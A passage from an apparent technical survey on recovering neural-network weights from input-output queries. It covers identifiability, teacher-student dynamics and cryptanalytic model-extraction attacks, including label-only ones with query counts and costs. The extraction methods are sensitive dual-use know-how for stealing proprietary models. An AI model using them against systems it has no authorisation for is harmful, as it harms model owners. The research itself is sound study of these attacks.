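The later layer can also hide part of the earlier one. If every second-layer neuron is off wherever a first-layer neuron switches, the output has no crease there, so the outsider can't locate the switch. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks in which each pair of neighbouring layers is identifiable but the whole network is not, so checking the layers separately isn't enough.

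It is less clear how common these extra symmetries are. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023) estimates that the chance of a network with random starting weights having none falls towards 0 as the network gets deeper, and rises towards 1 as its layers and input get wider. Trained weights may behave differently, and *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) shows that redundancy varies between weight settings of the same architecture.

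A ReLU network's outputs may not even reveal its depth. Zhang and Bölcskei give the example

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Both sides equal 0 when x is negative, x when x is between 0 and 1, and 1 when x is greater than 1. The left side has two inner layers of one neuron each, and the right side has one inner layer of two neurons. Zhang and Bölcskei also translate ReLU networks into formulas in a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1. Apart from degenerate cases, two networks compute the same function on a box of inputs exactly when the axioms of that logic turn one network's formula into the other's.

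Depth isn't always ambiguous, though. For most architectures, Grillo and Montúfar find a region of weights whose functions a shallower network of any width could compute only with specially tuned weights.

### What breaks uniqueness in practice

Trained networks often have more neurons than they need. If two neurons in a layer have the same incoming weights and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so 3·ReLU(x − 1) and 10·ReLU(x − 1) − 7·ReLU(x − 1) are the same function. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) lists having no such "twin" neurons as a necessary condition for the weights to be unique. An overparameterised student always has spare neurons, so its weights cannot be unique even when it matches the teacher perfectly.

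The theorems also assume that the outsider can try every input. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) instead defines identifiability relative to a chosen set of inputs, which may be finite. Compare these two functions:

ReLU(x − 1.5)

½·ReLU(x − 1) + ½·ReLU(x − 2)

Suppose a one-neuron network and a two-neuron network give the same output at every whole number, but their outputs at x = 1.5 are 0 and 0.25. Someone who tests only whole numbers can't tell which network they have, though they would need only one test at x = 1.5 to find out. Yes-or-no answers are more limiting still, because ten of them can form only 1,024 combinations, while the weights have infinitely many possible settings. *Networks with Finite VC Dimension* (Kůrková and Sanguineti, 2025) describes networks on finite domains as typically highly redundant for this reason.

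This matters for language models, whose inputs are sequences of fragments from a fixed list. They also use a more complicated design, the transformer. Researchers have only recently started to classify its symmetries, according to Grillo and Montúfar.

Rounded outputs can fail to identify a network even when exact outputs would. Suppose the first neuron in Ramakrishnan's f computes ReLU(1.001x₁ + x₂ − 2), and its counterpart in g is again the exact reverse. The linear terms no longer cancel, so the two networks' outputs differ by 0.001·x₁, which is at most 0.01 in size for inputs between −10 and 10. An outsider who sees the outputs rounded to one decimal place will rarely notice a difference, even though every neuron in g is the reverse of its counterpart in f.

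*How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks* (2019) describes a more extreme example, in which functions stay within 1/k of zero on a square of inputs but are so steep in places that the weights of any network computing them must grow without limit as k grows. A network with all its weights at zero gives nearly the same outputs. Two networks can therefore behave almost identically even if no equivalent versions of them have similar weights.

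Hard labels leave even more of the weights undetermined. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* notes that adding the same function of the input, not just the same constant, to all the logits leaves every label unchanged. Suppose a neuron in the last inner layer has outgoing weights of 3, 1 and 0 to the logits for cat, dog and fox. Weights of 8, 6 and 5 would give the same labels, because they add five times the neuron's activation to each logit. Full probabilities have this ambiguity too.

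Chen and colleagues study networks with one output, where the label shows only whether that output is positive. They count a copy as equivalent if its output is always the original's multiplied by the same positive constant, because labels also hide the overall scale of the logits.

Even a whole neuron can be undetectable from a model's labels. ReLU(x) − 1 and ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 5) − 1 are both positive exactly when x is greater than 1, so their labels always match, although only the second has a neuron that switches on at 5. In general, labels reveal a neuron's switching point only where it meets the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the label changes. Attacks that recover weights from labels search for the points where the two meet.

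### Non-identifiability and weak relationships

Statisticians usually want their models to be identifiable. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, argue that the lack of identifiability is part of what sets neural networks apart. They compare two ways to predict an outcome Y from an input x, where s is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

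Logistic model: s(α + βx)

One-neuron network: γ + δ·s(α + βx)

In the logistic model, each function comes from only one setting of α and β. In the network, when δ is 0, the output is γ for any α and β.

Suppose x follows a bell curve centred on zero, and Y is 1 half the time overall but slightly more often when x is far from zero in either direction. The logistic model with the lowest average squared error then ignores x and always predicts ½. A steep curve would greatly overstate the weak pattern, and a gentle curve is nearly a straight line, which fits a symmetrical pattern no better than a constant. The network can do better by making δ small and placing a low step at x = 1, so that its prediction is slightly higher above 1 than below.

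Chatterjee and Sudijono prove in general that the best network with at least one inner layer predicts better than a constant whenever x carries any information about the average value of Y, under mild conditions on the network's width and the inputs. They also prove that if a smooth model is identifiable in a strong sense and can compute a constant, its best fit to some real relationship between x and Y is that constant.

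The difference comes from how each model's predictions can move away from a constant. An identifiable model with d parameters has only one setting that predicts that constant, and small adjustments to it can change the predictions in only d independent ways. Some faint pattern will be unrelated to all of them. The network has infinitely many settings that predict the same constant, one for each choice of α and β. At each setting, changing δ adds a step in a different place, and at least one of those steps will fit the pattern.

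However, non-identifiability alone doesn't make a model perform well. Replacing β in the logistic model with a product β₁β₂ makes the parameters non-identifiable, but the model still computes the same functions and fails on the same data. The theorem also concerns the best possible network with unlimited data, and doesn't establish whether training would find it.

The result rules out a general guarantee that a model's behaviour reveals one true structure. No smooth type of model can both be identifiable in this strong sense at every setting of its weights and pick up every faint relationship. But the argument relies on settings where the model computes a constant, so a trained network that computes something else may still be identifiable.

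Patterns that barely affect a model's output are the hardest to trace back to its weights. If a trained one-neuron network has δ = 0.001, changing α and β can't move its output by more than 0.001. An outsider whose measurements are less precise than that can't tell where the step is.

When several structures fit a model's outputs, an outsider can still rely on what they have in common. Ramakrishnan's f and g both have creases along the lines x₁ + x₂ = 2, x₁ = −1 and x₂ = −1, which an outsider can locate from the outputs. But the neuron that depends on x₁ + x₂ is active above 2 in f and below 2 in g, so an outsider cannot tell from the outputs whether the model has a neuron that detects large values of x₁ + x₂. Inspecting the weights would settle this, although even then more than one circuit may explain the same behaviour.

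## Why some networks are easier to recover than others of the same size

Even when a teacher's outputs determine its weights, a student trained on those outputs may never find the weights. Sandbrink and colleagues compared groups of teachers that all had eight neurons and two inputs. Students that also had eight neurons recovered the teachers in one group in 50.5% of runs, and those in another group in 7.6%. The groups differed in how the teachers' neurons were arranged relative to one another. This arrangement matters because of how a student's neurons come to match a teacher's, a process that physicists worked out for simple networks in the 1990s.

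### From a shared guess to separate neurons

*Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (Saad and Solla, 1995) derives equations for a student network's progress as it learns from a teacher network. Both networks have one inner layer of neurons with an S-shaped activation function. The output is the unweighted sum of the activations, so the student has only incoming weights to learn. It receives random inputs one at a time, each paired with the teacher's output, and adjusts its weights after each pair.

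The equations follow the overlap between each student neuron i and each teacher neuron n:

R_in = J_i · B_n

Here J_i and B_n are the two neurons' lists of incoming weights, and the dot means multiplying corresponding weights and adding the products. Saad and Solla concentrate on teachers whose neurons have an overlap of 1 with themselves and 0 with each other. A student neuron that copies one of them exactly has an overlap of 1 with it and 0 with the rest. When there are many inputs, the overlaps between student and teacher neurons and among the student's own neurons determine the average error, so a few equations can describe the learning of thousands of weights.

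With three neurons in each network, all the student's neurons soon come to compute the same function. Each has an overlap of about 0.26 with every teacher neuron. If the student learns in small steps, its error at this point is 0.0203, about 96% lower than the 0.5 of a network that always outputs zero, even though none of its neurons matches any particular teacher neuron. The error then hardly changes for a long time, a stage known as the plateau.

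The plateau ends because the student's random starting weights give each student neuron slightly more overlap with some teacher neurons than with others. These differences grow until each student neuron overlaps mainly with one teacher neuron, which physicists call specialisation. The error then falls towards zero. The plateau lasts longer if the learning steps are smaller or the starting overlaps are more nearly equal. Someone who compared only the outputs could easily mistake a student on the plateau for one that had almost recovered the teacher.

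How students learn also depends on the teacher. If some teacher neurons affect the output more than others, students specialise in several steps, starting with the most influential neurons. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* reports a related pattern in restricted Boltzmann machines, networks that learn to generate data. When the teacher's weights are correlated, students learn them in more detail as the number of examples grows.

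Progress can be slow again near the end. *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (Couto, Mourão and colleagues, 2025) shows that close to an exact match, the error in the weights along a given direction shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), where t is the training time and λ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from the match. If one direction has a hundredth of the curvature of another, its error takes a hundred times as long to shrink by the same factor. The student therefore takes longest to learn the combinations of weights that affect its output least.

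A student with more neurons than its teacher can specialise in more than one way. In *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021), a student's four neurons split into two pairs, and each pair came to imitate one of the teacher's two neurons. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) describes a less clear-cut division in ReLU students, where every student neuron kept some overlap with the teacher's neurons.

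### When there are enough examples but no efficient way to use them

A student network can't specialise if it has too few examples, whatever learning method it uses. The review *Neural networks* (2023) reports that below a certain number of examples, networks of this kind do no better than a linear model, which has no inner neurons.

In *The committee machine*, Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018) calculated how many examples it takes for a student network to start to specialise when each neuron outputs only +1 or −1 and the final answer is the sign of the sum of those outputs. For a teacher with two inner neurons and normally distributed weights, the best possible student starts to specialise at about 2.04 examples per input, or about 2,040 examples if the teacher has 1,000 inputs. With fewer examples, even the best student gives both its neurons the same weights.

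For a teacher of the same size whose weights are all +1 or −1, about 1.54 examples per input are enough in principle to predict all its answers. But approximate message passing, an algorithm that repeatedly revises its estimate of each weight, needs about 1.99. With 1.7 examples per input, the algorithm fails to predict the teacher perfectly, even though the data contain enough information to do so.

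The gap between the best possible student and message passing is much wider for teachers with many inner neurons. The best possible student specialises at about 7.65 examples per weight. Its error then drops sharply, and would be roughly 0.01 at 100 examples per weight. Message passing remains on a plateau with an error of about 0.28, where guessing would give 0.5. It can't reach the lowest possible error unless the number of examples per input grows at least as fast as the square of the number of inner neurons.

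Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm outperforms message passing on this problem, but nobody has proved it, and the calculation depends on an unproven technical assumption. The student is also given the teacher's architecture and the distribution from which the teacher's weights were drawn, while a real outsider may have neither.

More recent work has found similar gaps in other networks. In *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025), students that started from random weights specialised only with more data than the theory requires. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) studies networks whose inner layer grows with their input. Even where algorithms found the specialised solution, training time grew exponentially with the number of inputs. A companion paper,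 *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025), reports this difficulty only for certain target functions, so the difficulty depends on the teacher as well as on network size.

### Three ways to arrange a teacher's neurons

Most of this theory assumes teachers with random weights. Sandbrink and colleagues asked how much that assumption hides. They built three groups of teachers and measured how often students recovered them:

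- Maximally dissimilar teachers have neurons whose weights point in directions as different from one another as possible. Half the neurons add to the output and half subtract from it.
- Standard teachers have normally distributed incoming weights and no biases, as in much earlier theory.
- Minimally dissimilar teachers have neurons that all point within 22.5 degrees of a common direction, and all of them add to the output.

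The researchers varied the number of neurons while keeping the number of inputs at two, and varied the number of inputs while keeping the number of neurons at four. Each student had as many neurons as its teacher and trained on 10,000 random inputs. The table gives the percentage of completed runs in which ReLU students recovered their teacher.

| Neurons | Inputs | Maximally dissimilar | Standard | Minimally dissimilar |
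|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 71.7 | 67.2 | 52.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 64.8 | 48.3 | 31.1 |
| 8 | 2 | 50.5 | 27.1 | 7.6 |
| 16 | 2 | 3.0 | 10.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 80.5 | 73.8 | 54.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 82.1 | 78.5 | 63.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 72.5 | 63.0 | 48.0 |

The order of the three groups is the same in every row except the 16-neuron row, where standard teachers come first. That exception is weak evidence, because only 267 to 302 of the 1,500 runs in each group finished in time. The order also holds for other activation functions. With four neurons and two inputs, students that used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, recovered 80.3% of maximally dissimilar teachers and 9.7% of minimally dissimilar ones. For tanh, the figures were 82.0% and 38.2%.

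Slow training is unlikely to explain these differences. The researchers followed the slope of the loss with a precise numerical solver and then refined the result with a second method. For networks with four neurons and two inputs, a wide gap also separated the losses below the 10⁻¹⁸ threshold for success from those above it. Most of the unsuccessful students had therefore settled on a different solution.

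The three groups differ in the directions of their neurons and in the rules that set their biases and outgoing weights. The paper's main text gives standard teachers outgoing weights of 1 or −1, while its appendix gives them normally distributed ones. To separate the effects of directions and signs, the researchers built teachers with dissimilar directions but equal signs, and teachers with similar directions but mixed signs. Students did only slightly better on either kind than on minimally dissimilar teachers, so a teacher needs both varied directions and varied signs to be easy to recover.

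### Where students get stuck

A ReLU neuron switches on at a boundary, and training can push that boundary beyond all the examples. If no example has x above 4, for instance, ReLU(x − 5) outputs zero every time, so training gets no information about how to improve the neuron's weights. A neuron can also be on for every example, in which case it adds only a straight-line function. When training gets stuck in either of these ways, Sandbrink and colleagues call the result an out-of-bounds minimum. In an interior minimum, every neuron's boundary lies among the examples, but the arrangement is still wrong. For example, two student neurons may have matched the same teacher neuron and left another unmatched.

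Recovery depends a lot on where the student starts. In tests with one teacher neuron and one student neuron, students that began at a wide angle to the teacher often turned further away and went out of bounds. Students whose outgoing weight began with the wrong sign never recovered the teacher.

Random starting weights help to explain why dissimilar neurons are easier to recover. They give student neurons varied directions and signs, so if the teacher's neurons are varied too, each one is likely to have a student neuron nearby that can move towards it. If the teacher's neurons all point the same way and have positive signs, many student neurons start far from all of them. For two teacher neurons in two dimensions, the paper proves that the expected starting similarity, with the best pairing of student and teacher neurons, is proportional to sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the teacher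 neurons. This similarity is zero when the teacher neurons point the same way and greatest when they point in opposite directions.

The experiments suggest that similar neurons make a network harder to recover, at least for small networks, even though a student could learn the neurons' large common component first and refine it later, much as Saad and Solla's students do on the plateau. Starting similarity is only part of the explanation. It predicted better than chance which students would succeed and which would go out of bounds, but not which would reach an interior minimum. Sandbrink and colleagues suggest that dissimilar teacher neurons also pull the student's neurons apart during training, so that each moves toward a different target.

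In ordinary training with limited data, students did slightly worse when the teacher neurons had equal signs. The mathematical analysis seems at first to favour the opposite conclusion, but it assumes unlimited normally distributed data and outgoing weights that are always at their best values. Under these assumptions, with two teacher neurons and no biases, every student succeeds when the signs are equal, but some get stuck when the signs are opposite, in interior minima where both student neurons align with the same teacher neuron.

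This is probably because unlimited normally distributed data have no edge, so a neuron can't go out of bounds. In the one-neuron version of the analysis, some students' boundaries move far out before returning. With limited data, those boundaries would pass the last example and stay there. The larger experiments fit this account, since students of maximally dissimilar teachers had fewer out-of-bounds neurons but reached interior minima more often. The effect of the angle between two teacher neurons with opposite signs is less clear. According to the main text, wider angles left more students stuck in ordinary training, but according to the appendix, success roughly rose with the angle.

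The analysis suggested making the outgoing weights learn faster, so that a neuron can correct its sign before its boundary leaves the data. The researchers did this and also slowed the learning of the inner biases, changing each rate by up to a factor of ten. Success rates rose substantially for all three groups, mainly because fewer neurons went out of bounds. Switching to Adam, a popular training algorithm, didn't help. Some of the difficulty of a hard teacher therefore comes from how the student learns.

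Students can also appear to have stopped when they haven't. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, found long channels in which the loss falls extremely slowly. Two neurons in the network become nearly identical, while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions. For a smooth activation function σ, the pair

50·σ(x + 0.01) − 50·σ(x − 0.01)

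is almost equal to the slope of σ at x. The two neurons together do something that neither does alone, so matching them individually to a teacher's neurons would be misleading. Channels were more common when the function to be learned was rougher, and networks in them had about the same loss as networks in ordinary minima.

### Combining several wider students

One remedy is to give the student more neurons than it needs and remove the surplus later. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for one teacher with four neurons and 16 inputs, only 2 of 1,024 students the same size as the teacher succeeded, compared with 72 of 128 students with eight times as many neurons. Both groups used the same total computation.

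Extra neurons in the student help because they increase the number of perfect solutions faster than the number of points where training can stall. Sandbrink and colleagues cite a count that includes only the stalling points that arise from symmetries. Perfect solutions outnumber these once the student has about 1.5 times as many neurons as the teacher. That ratio is the same for every teacher, so it can't explain why some teachers are harder to recover than others.

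In a wide student that matches its teacher perfectly, the neurons beyond one copy of each teacher neuron are duplicates or have effects that cancel out. Surplus neurons tend to differ from one student to the next, while copies of the teacher's neurons recur. Expand-and-Cluster uses this difference in five steps:

1. Train students of increasing width for a short time, to find a width at which the loss gets close to zero.
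2. Train several students of that width on the teacher's outputs, from different random starting weights.
3. Pool the first-layer neurons of all the students and group those with similar incoming weights. Discard groups that are too small or whose members point in different directions, and merge each remaining group into one neuron.
4. If the teacher has more layers, keep the recovered layer fixed, train new students for the rest and repeat.
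5. Adjust the weights of the complete network with a last round of training.

For a teacher with four neurons, the researchers trained 20 students with 16 neurons each, giving a pool of 320 neurons. They kept only groups with at least 16 members. If nearly all the students contain the four teacher neurons, four large groups should remain, no matter how the surplus neurons are scattered.

They tested the method on 150 synthetic teachers with two, four or eight neurons and between 2 and 32 inputs. These teachers were meant to be difficult to recover, and their neurons often had parallel boundaries, which divide the input space into patterns like a checkerboard. With students four times as wide as the teacher, the method recovered 118 teachers. It found exactly the right number of neurons in 111 of those and at most four extra in the other seven.

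Teachers with many neurons for their number of inputs were the hardest to recover. For one with eight neurons and two inputs, the students' loss was still falling slowly after more than a day of training, so some of the 32 failures may have happened only because training ended too soon.

### Larger networks trained on real data

All of these teachers are tiny, and none was trained for a task, so they have no task accuracy. Yet some are several times easier to recover than others of the same size, so ease of recovery can vary for reasons unrelated to how well a model performs. These results may not apply to trained networks, which don't have random weights and may not resemble Sandbrink and colleagues' three groups either. A direct test would compare trained networks of equal size and accuracy that differ in how similar their neurons are, but none of these experiments does that.

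Expand-and-Cluster shows that student networks can recover some trained networks. Martinelli and colleagues applied the method to teacher networks with one inner layer of 64 to 256 neurons, trained to classify handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing or CIFAR-10 photographs. The average mismatch between recovered and original neurons was equivalent to an angle of one or two degrees for the digits and about ten degrees for the photographs. The method also recovered a digit classifier with three layers of 30 neurons, although the recovered version had four extra neurons in the last layer.

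According to the paper's abstract, the recovered layer has less than 10% more neurons than the original, which holds for 10 of the 15 teachers with one inner layer. The excess was 12% for a ReLU network trained on digits, 28% for a softplus network trained on clothing, and 92% for a ReLU network trained on photographs, which was recovered with about 123 neurons instead of 64. Another network of the same size, trained on the same photographs but with a different activation function, was recovered with exactly 64. The 123-neuron network still gave nearly the same outputs as its teacher.

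An average can hide a neuron that the method missed. In one softplus run on digits, the worst match was about 71 degrees off. Students also learn nothing about the weights attached to corner pixels, because those pixels look the same in almost every picture of a digit. The researchers left those pixels out when they grouped the neurons. The students trained on the teacher's logits, and hard labels would not have been enough.

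The original method worked on digit classifiers with up to 256 neurons. *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that it at first failed on one with 512. The students' loss was only about 10⁻⁴ on the digits but about 5 on pictures of clothing, and the average distance between the recovered neurons and the originals corresponded to an angle of 73 degrees. The teacher had about 407,000 parameters, but the students were trained on its outputs for only 60,000 images, and they fitted those outputs without finding its weights.

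Flipping the images or adding ordinary random noise did not solve the problem. Ordinary noise makes some pixels lighter and others darker, so it largely cancels out when a neuron adds up all 784 pixels, and the neuron's activation hardly changes. The researchers then used noise that lightened every pixel in some copies of an image and darkened every pixel in others. This varied the neurons' activations much more, and the method recovered all 512 neurons almost exactly. The teacher had seemed hard to recover because of the inputs the students trained on.

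In another test, the teachers and students could use only 5,000 digit images. Using the original images alone, the students recovered teachers with up to 32 neurons. Adding the lighter and darker copies raised the limit to 256. Recovering a teacher with 512 neurons also required new images, made by cutting up the digits and joining the pieces in three-by-three grids. That teacher had about 80 times as many parameters as there were original images.

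## Recovering weights by choosing the queries

The students described so far mostly learned from inputs fixed before training began. With ReLU networks, an outsider who can choose each input after seeing the earlier answers has an advantage, because they can find the inputs at which a single neuron switches on. Researchers call this approach cryptanalytic extraction because it borrows methods from codebreaking. On small networks it can recover weights to about ten decimal places.

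### What a bend reveals

Suppose a model computes f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 4) + 1, and an outsider knows only that it consists of one ReLU neuron and a constant. Four queries give these answers:

| x | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 1 | 1 | 7 | 13 |

The first two answers lie on a flat line at height 1. The last two lie on the line 6x − 11, with slope 6. The lines meet at x = 2, so the neuron switches on there, and the outsider can now predict the model's answer to any input. Further queries can't separate the 3 from the 2, because 6·ReLU(x − 2) + 1 is the same function. This is the rescaling ambiguity again, and it doesn't affect the outsider's predictions.

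The flat side also shows that the neuron is off below 2. In a larger network, other neurons add slopes on both sides of the bend, so an outsider may know a neuron's weights up to a factor but not whether that factor is positive or negative. Finding the sign takes a separate step, which has often been the harder one.

With two inputs, a neuron in the first layer switches on along a straight line, and the slope of the line gives the ratio of the neuron's two weights. Neurons in later layers switch on along lines that have corners. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₂ − ReLU(x₁ − 2)) switches on along the line x₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 2), which is level until x₁ = 2 and then rises. The corner is where the first-layer neuron ReLU(x₁ − 2) switches on.

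Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, used this geometry to recover a network's weights. They proved that when two neurons' switching lines cross, the line that bends belongs to the neuron in the later layer, apart from vanishingly rare exceptions. If neither line bends, the neurons are in the same layer. The sharpness of the bend gives the weight between the two neurons. If the lines of every connected pair of neurons cross somewhere, the pattern determines the architecture and the weights of every hidden layer, up to reordering and rescaling. Their algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

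A year later, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended the recovery to deeper layers. The attack recovers the first layer, uses it to calculate what the second layer receives, and then recovers the second layer in the same way. For a network with 80 inputs, inner layers of 40 and 20 neurons and one output, a later comparison reports that the attack took about 690,000 queries and 40 seconds. The copy's outputs were within about three billionths of the original's.

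The 2020 attack could determine some signs only in time that grew exponentially with the number of neurons, a problem that other cryptographers solved in 2024. The 2020 attack also assumed that the outsider knew the architecture and could read the network's raw output to many digits.

### Finding the architecture as well

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the first of those assumptions in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*. They guess the number of neurons in a layer, begin the extraction as if the guess were right, and look for signs that it is wrong.

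Suppose a layer has two neurons and the outsider guesses three. Nothing in the next layer depends on the nonexistent third neuron, so every weight list recovered there ends in a zero, such as (0.7, −1.2, 0). The number of zeros at the end equals the number of surplus neurons. A second test checks for missing neurons using the step that determines signs. That step constructs two inputs, one of which should give exactly the same output as a reference input. This works only if the outsider has found every neuron in the layer, because a missing one changes the output in ways the outsider can't control.

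The method found the correct architecture of every network tested. The largest in the paper's main results has 784 inputs, two inner layers of 64 neurons and ten outputs, and was trained on handwritten digits. Extracting it took about 13.6 million queries and two and a half hours with the first test, and 8.4 million queries and 44 minutes with the second. The first test's runs on three of the smaller networks were not complete attacks, because the researchers supplied the correct signs. All the networks returned raw outputs. Under these conditions, keeping the architecture secret gives the owner little protection.

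### When only the label is visible

Most classifiers offered to the public don't return raw outputs. For example, a model might answer "yes" when x₂ > ReLU(x₁ − 2) and "no" otherwise. Its decision boundary is the switching line from the earlier example, with the same corner at x₁ = 2, so an outsider who sees only labels can still locate the neuron that causes the corner.

Recovering weights takes many queries when the model returns only labels. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the range in which the boundary lies, so locating one point on it to twelve decimal places takes about 40 queries. To measure the boundary's tilt, the outsider must locate it separately along each input, and a small picture of a digit has 784 inputs. The outsider must repeat this measurement on both sides of every corner in the boundary.

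*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, the 2024 paper that compared weights to a cipher's key, gave the first attack of this kind, but the attack's running time grew exponentially. In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues published an attack they described as polynomial, meaning that its running time grows as a fixed power of the network's size. In their experiments on trained networks, though, they looked inside the model to calculate tilts and detect neurons switching.

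Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute the description of the attack as polynomial. The attack can recover a neuron only if the queries reach inputs where that neuron switches on or off, and some neurons almost never switch. They trained networks with 20 layers, mostly 256 neurons wide, on pictures of digits and clothing, and measured how often each neuron was on for random inputs. Among the neurons in each layer that were closest to being always on or always off, the chance of finding one in its rarer state fell exponentially with depth. The number of useful corners found for a neuron was closely proportional to how often it switched.

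A neuron that is always off can be left out because it contributes nothing, but leaving out one that is always on makes the recovery of the next layer inaccurate. When the researchers omitted one always-on neuron from the ninth layer, their estimates of neurons in the tenth improved with more data at first, then levelled off short of the true values.

Their remedy, cross-layer extraction, uses the fact that an always-on neuron is a straight-line function. For x between −10 and 10, for example, 3·ReLU(2x + 100) equals 6x + 300. The outsider can't see a bend, but can recover the 6x from its effect on neurons in the next layer. If several neurons in a layer are always on, the outsider can recover only mixtures of their weights. In a test on a layer with 13 such neurons, the recovered mixtures matched the true ones almost perfectly. The copy gives the right answers as long as those neurons stay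 on, even though the outsider can't determine each neuron's weights.

The exponential growth was measured on particular networks, not proved in general. Carlini and colleagues had noted that always-on neurons exist but considered them rare. Both views can be right, because shallow networks may have no such neurons while deep ones do. "Polynomial" is then a fair description only if every neuron switches on and off often enough to be found.

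*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, a later paper by the same three researchers, reports a complete attack on trained networks that uses only labels. Carlini and colleagues had already demonstrated a complete attack, but on an artificial network whose weights were set at right angles to each other and whose neurons were each active about half the time. Neither property is typical of trained networks.

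The new attack determines the signs without any extra queries. A neuron's weights influence the tilt of the decision boundary only on the side of a corner where the neuron is on. Comparing the neuron's direction with the tilts on both sides, over about 50 corners, usually shows which side that is. In a separate test on a network with five inner layers of 128 neurons, this method gave the correct sign for 506 of 510 neurons, while the older method got 337 right from the same corners. In that test, the method was given error-free values for the other weights it needed.

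The complete attack was tested on four networks with 784 inputs and either four or six inner layers of 16 neurons. No always-on neurons were found in them. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were on for at most 1% of random inputs, and each recovered weight list differed from the true one by less than 0.00001 after both were scaled to length 1. The copies agreed with the originals on 98.477% to 100% of 100,000 random noise inputs, but these figures don't measure agreement on actual pictures. The lowest agreement, probably caused by small numerical errors, was for a network in which the attack found all 64 inner neurons.

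Copying each four-layer network took about 5.3 billion queries, and each six-layer network about 106 billion. Finding corners and measuring the tilts around them used nearly all of these queries, at roughly 265,000 per corner. Even at a thousandth of a cent per query, copying a six-layer network would cost about $1 million. The network has only about 14,000 parameters, and anyone could train a similar one on the same public pictures for almost nothing.

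An attacker must also work out which corners belong to the same neuron. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, replaced the slow comparison in the 2025 attack with simpler ones. Sorting 2,000 corners took about a minute instead of an estimated 847 hours. They tested the attack on a digit classifier with 64 neurons per layer. Using only labels, they recovered the weights, apart from their signs, for the first two layers and for 26 neurons in the third. The first layer took about 21 million queries, the second 1.8 billion, and the 26 neurons in the third 4.9 billion.

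Chen and colleagues also carried out the first label-only attack on an image network with max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. They recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5 with about 2.1 billion queries. Convolutional layers are easier to recover in one respect, because they apply the same few weights across the whole image, so corners from different places help determine the same weights.

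### Full agreement with half the neurons missing

In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) combine the two ways of copying a model. They recover as many neurons as they can from the geometry of the decision boundary, then train the rest of the copy on the target's labels. This lets them count the recovered neurons and measure how often the same copy agrees with the target.

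The researchers targeted small networks that sort artificial clusters of points, and two larger ones trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Half the networks use ReLU, and the others use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. A neuron counts as recovered if the researchers accepted an estimate of its weights up to a scaling factor, which may be negative. For each task, the table shows the largest ReLU network and the largest leaky ReLU network. "Other inputs" are random points spread beyond the task's data, and the last column is for a student network trained only on labels.

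| Task and neuron type | Neurons recovered | Agreement on task inputs | Agreement on other inputs | Label-only student, task inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, ReLU | 139 of 256 | 100% | 43.35% | 100% |
| Clusters, leaky ReLU | 226 of 256 | 100% | 28.35% | 100% |
| Photographs, ReLU | 499 of 832 | 56.40% | 33.65% | 50.33% |
| Photographs, leaky ReLU | 807 of 832 | 58.29% | 33.83% | 52.86% |

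The copy in the first row matches its target on every task input, even though the attack found only 14 of the 64 neurons in the third inner layer and none in the fourth. In the last row, the attack found 97% of the neurons, but the copy disagrees with its target on more than 40% of the photographs.

The perfect score is weak evidence of copying, because the target sorts the clusters without error. In a separate run on the same ReLU network, most of the agreement came from training the output layer. Agreement was 3% with the recovered neurons alone, about 14% after the researchers estimated the biases, and 100% as soon as they trained the output layer on the target's labels, before any search for the correct signs. The copy's neurons separated the clusters well enough for the task, which they could do without matching the target's neurons. Away from the clusters, the two networks gave different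 answers more than half the time.

The photograph networks are consistent with the rule that complete recovery of the structure brings complete agreement, because their recovery was incomplete. The outsider recovered the directions of the 807 neurons but could not reliably recover their signs. Averaged over the layers, about 54% of the signs were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. A neuron with the wrong sign is on when it should be off, and in a network with four inner layers, such errors cause further errors in later layers. A count of recovered neurons is therefore of little use without knowing which parts of each neuron the outsider has recovered.

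The experiments are not attacks that an outsider could carry out, and Biswas and colleagues are careful to say so. Their program had privileged access at six points:

- It read the gap between the target's top scores to find the decision boundary.
- It read exact gradients, which give the boundary's tilt.
- It used the target's inner activations to sort corners by neuron.
- It used the true weights of earlier layers when recovering later ones.
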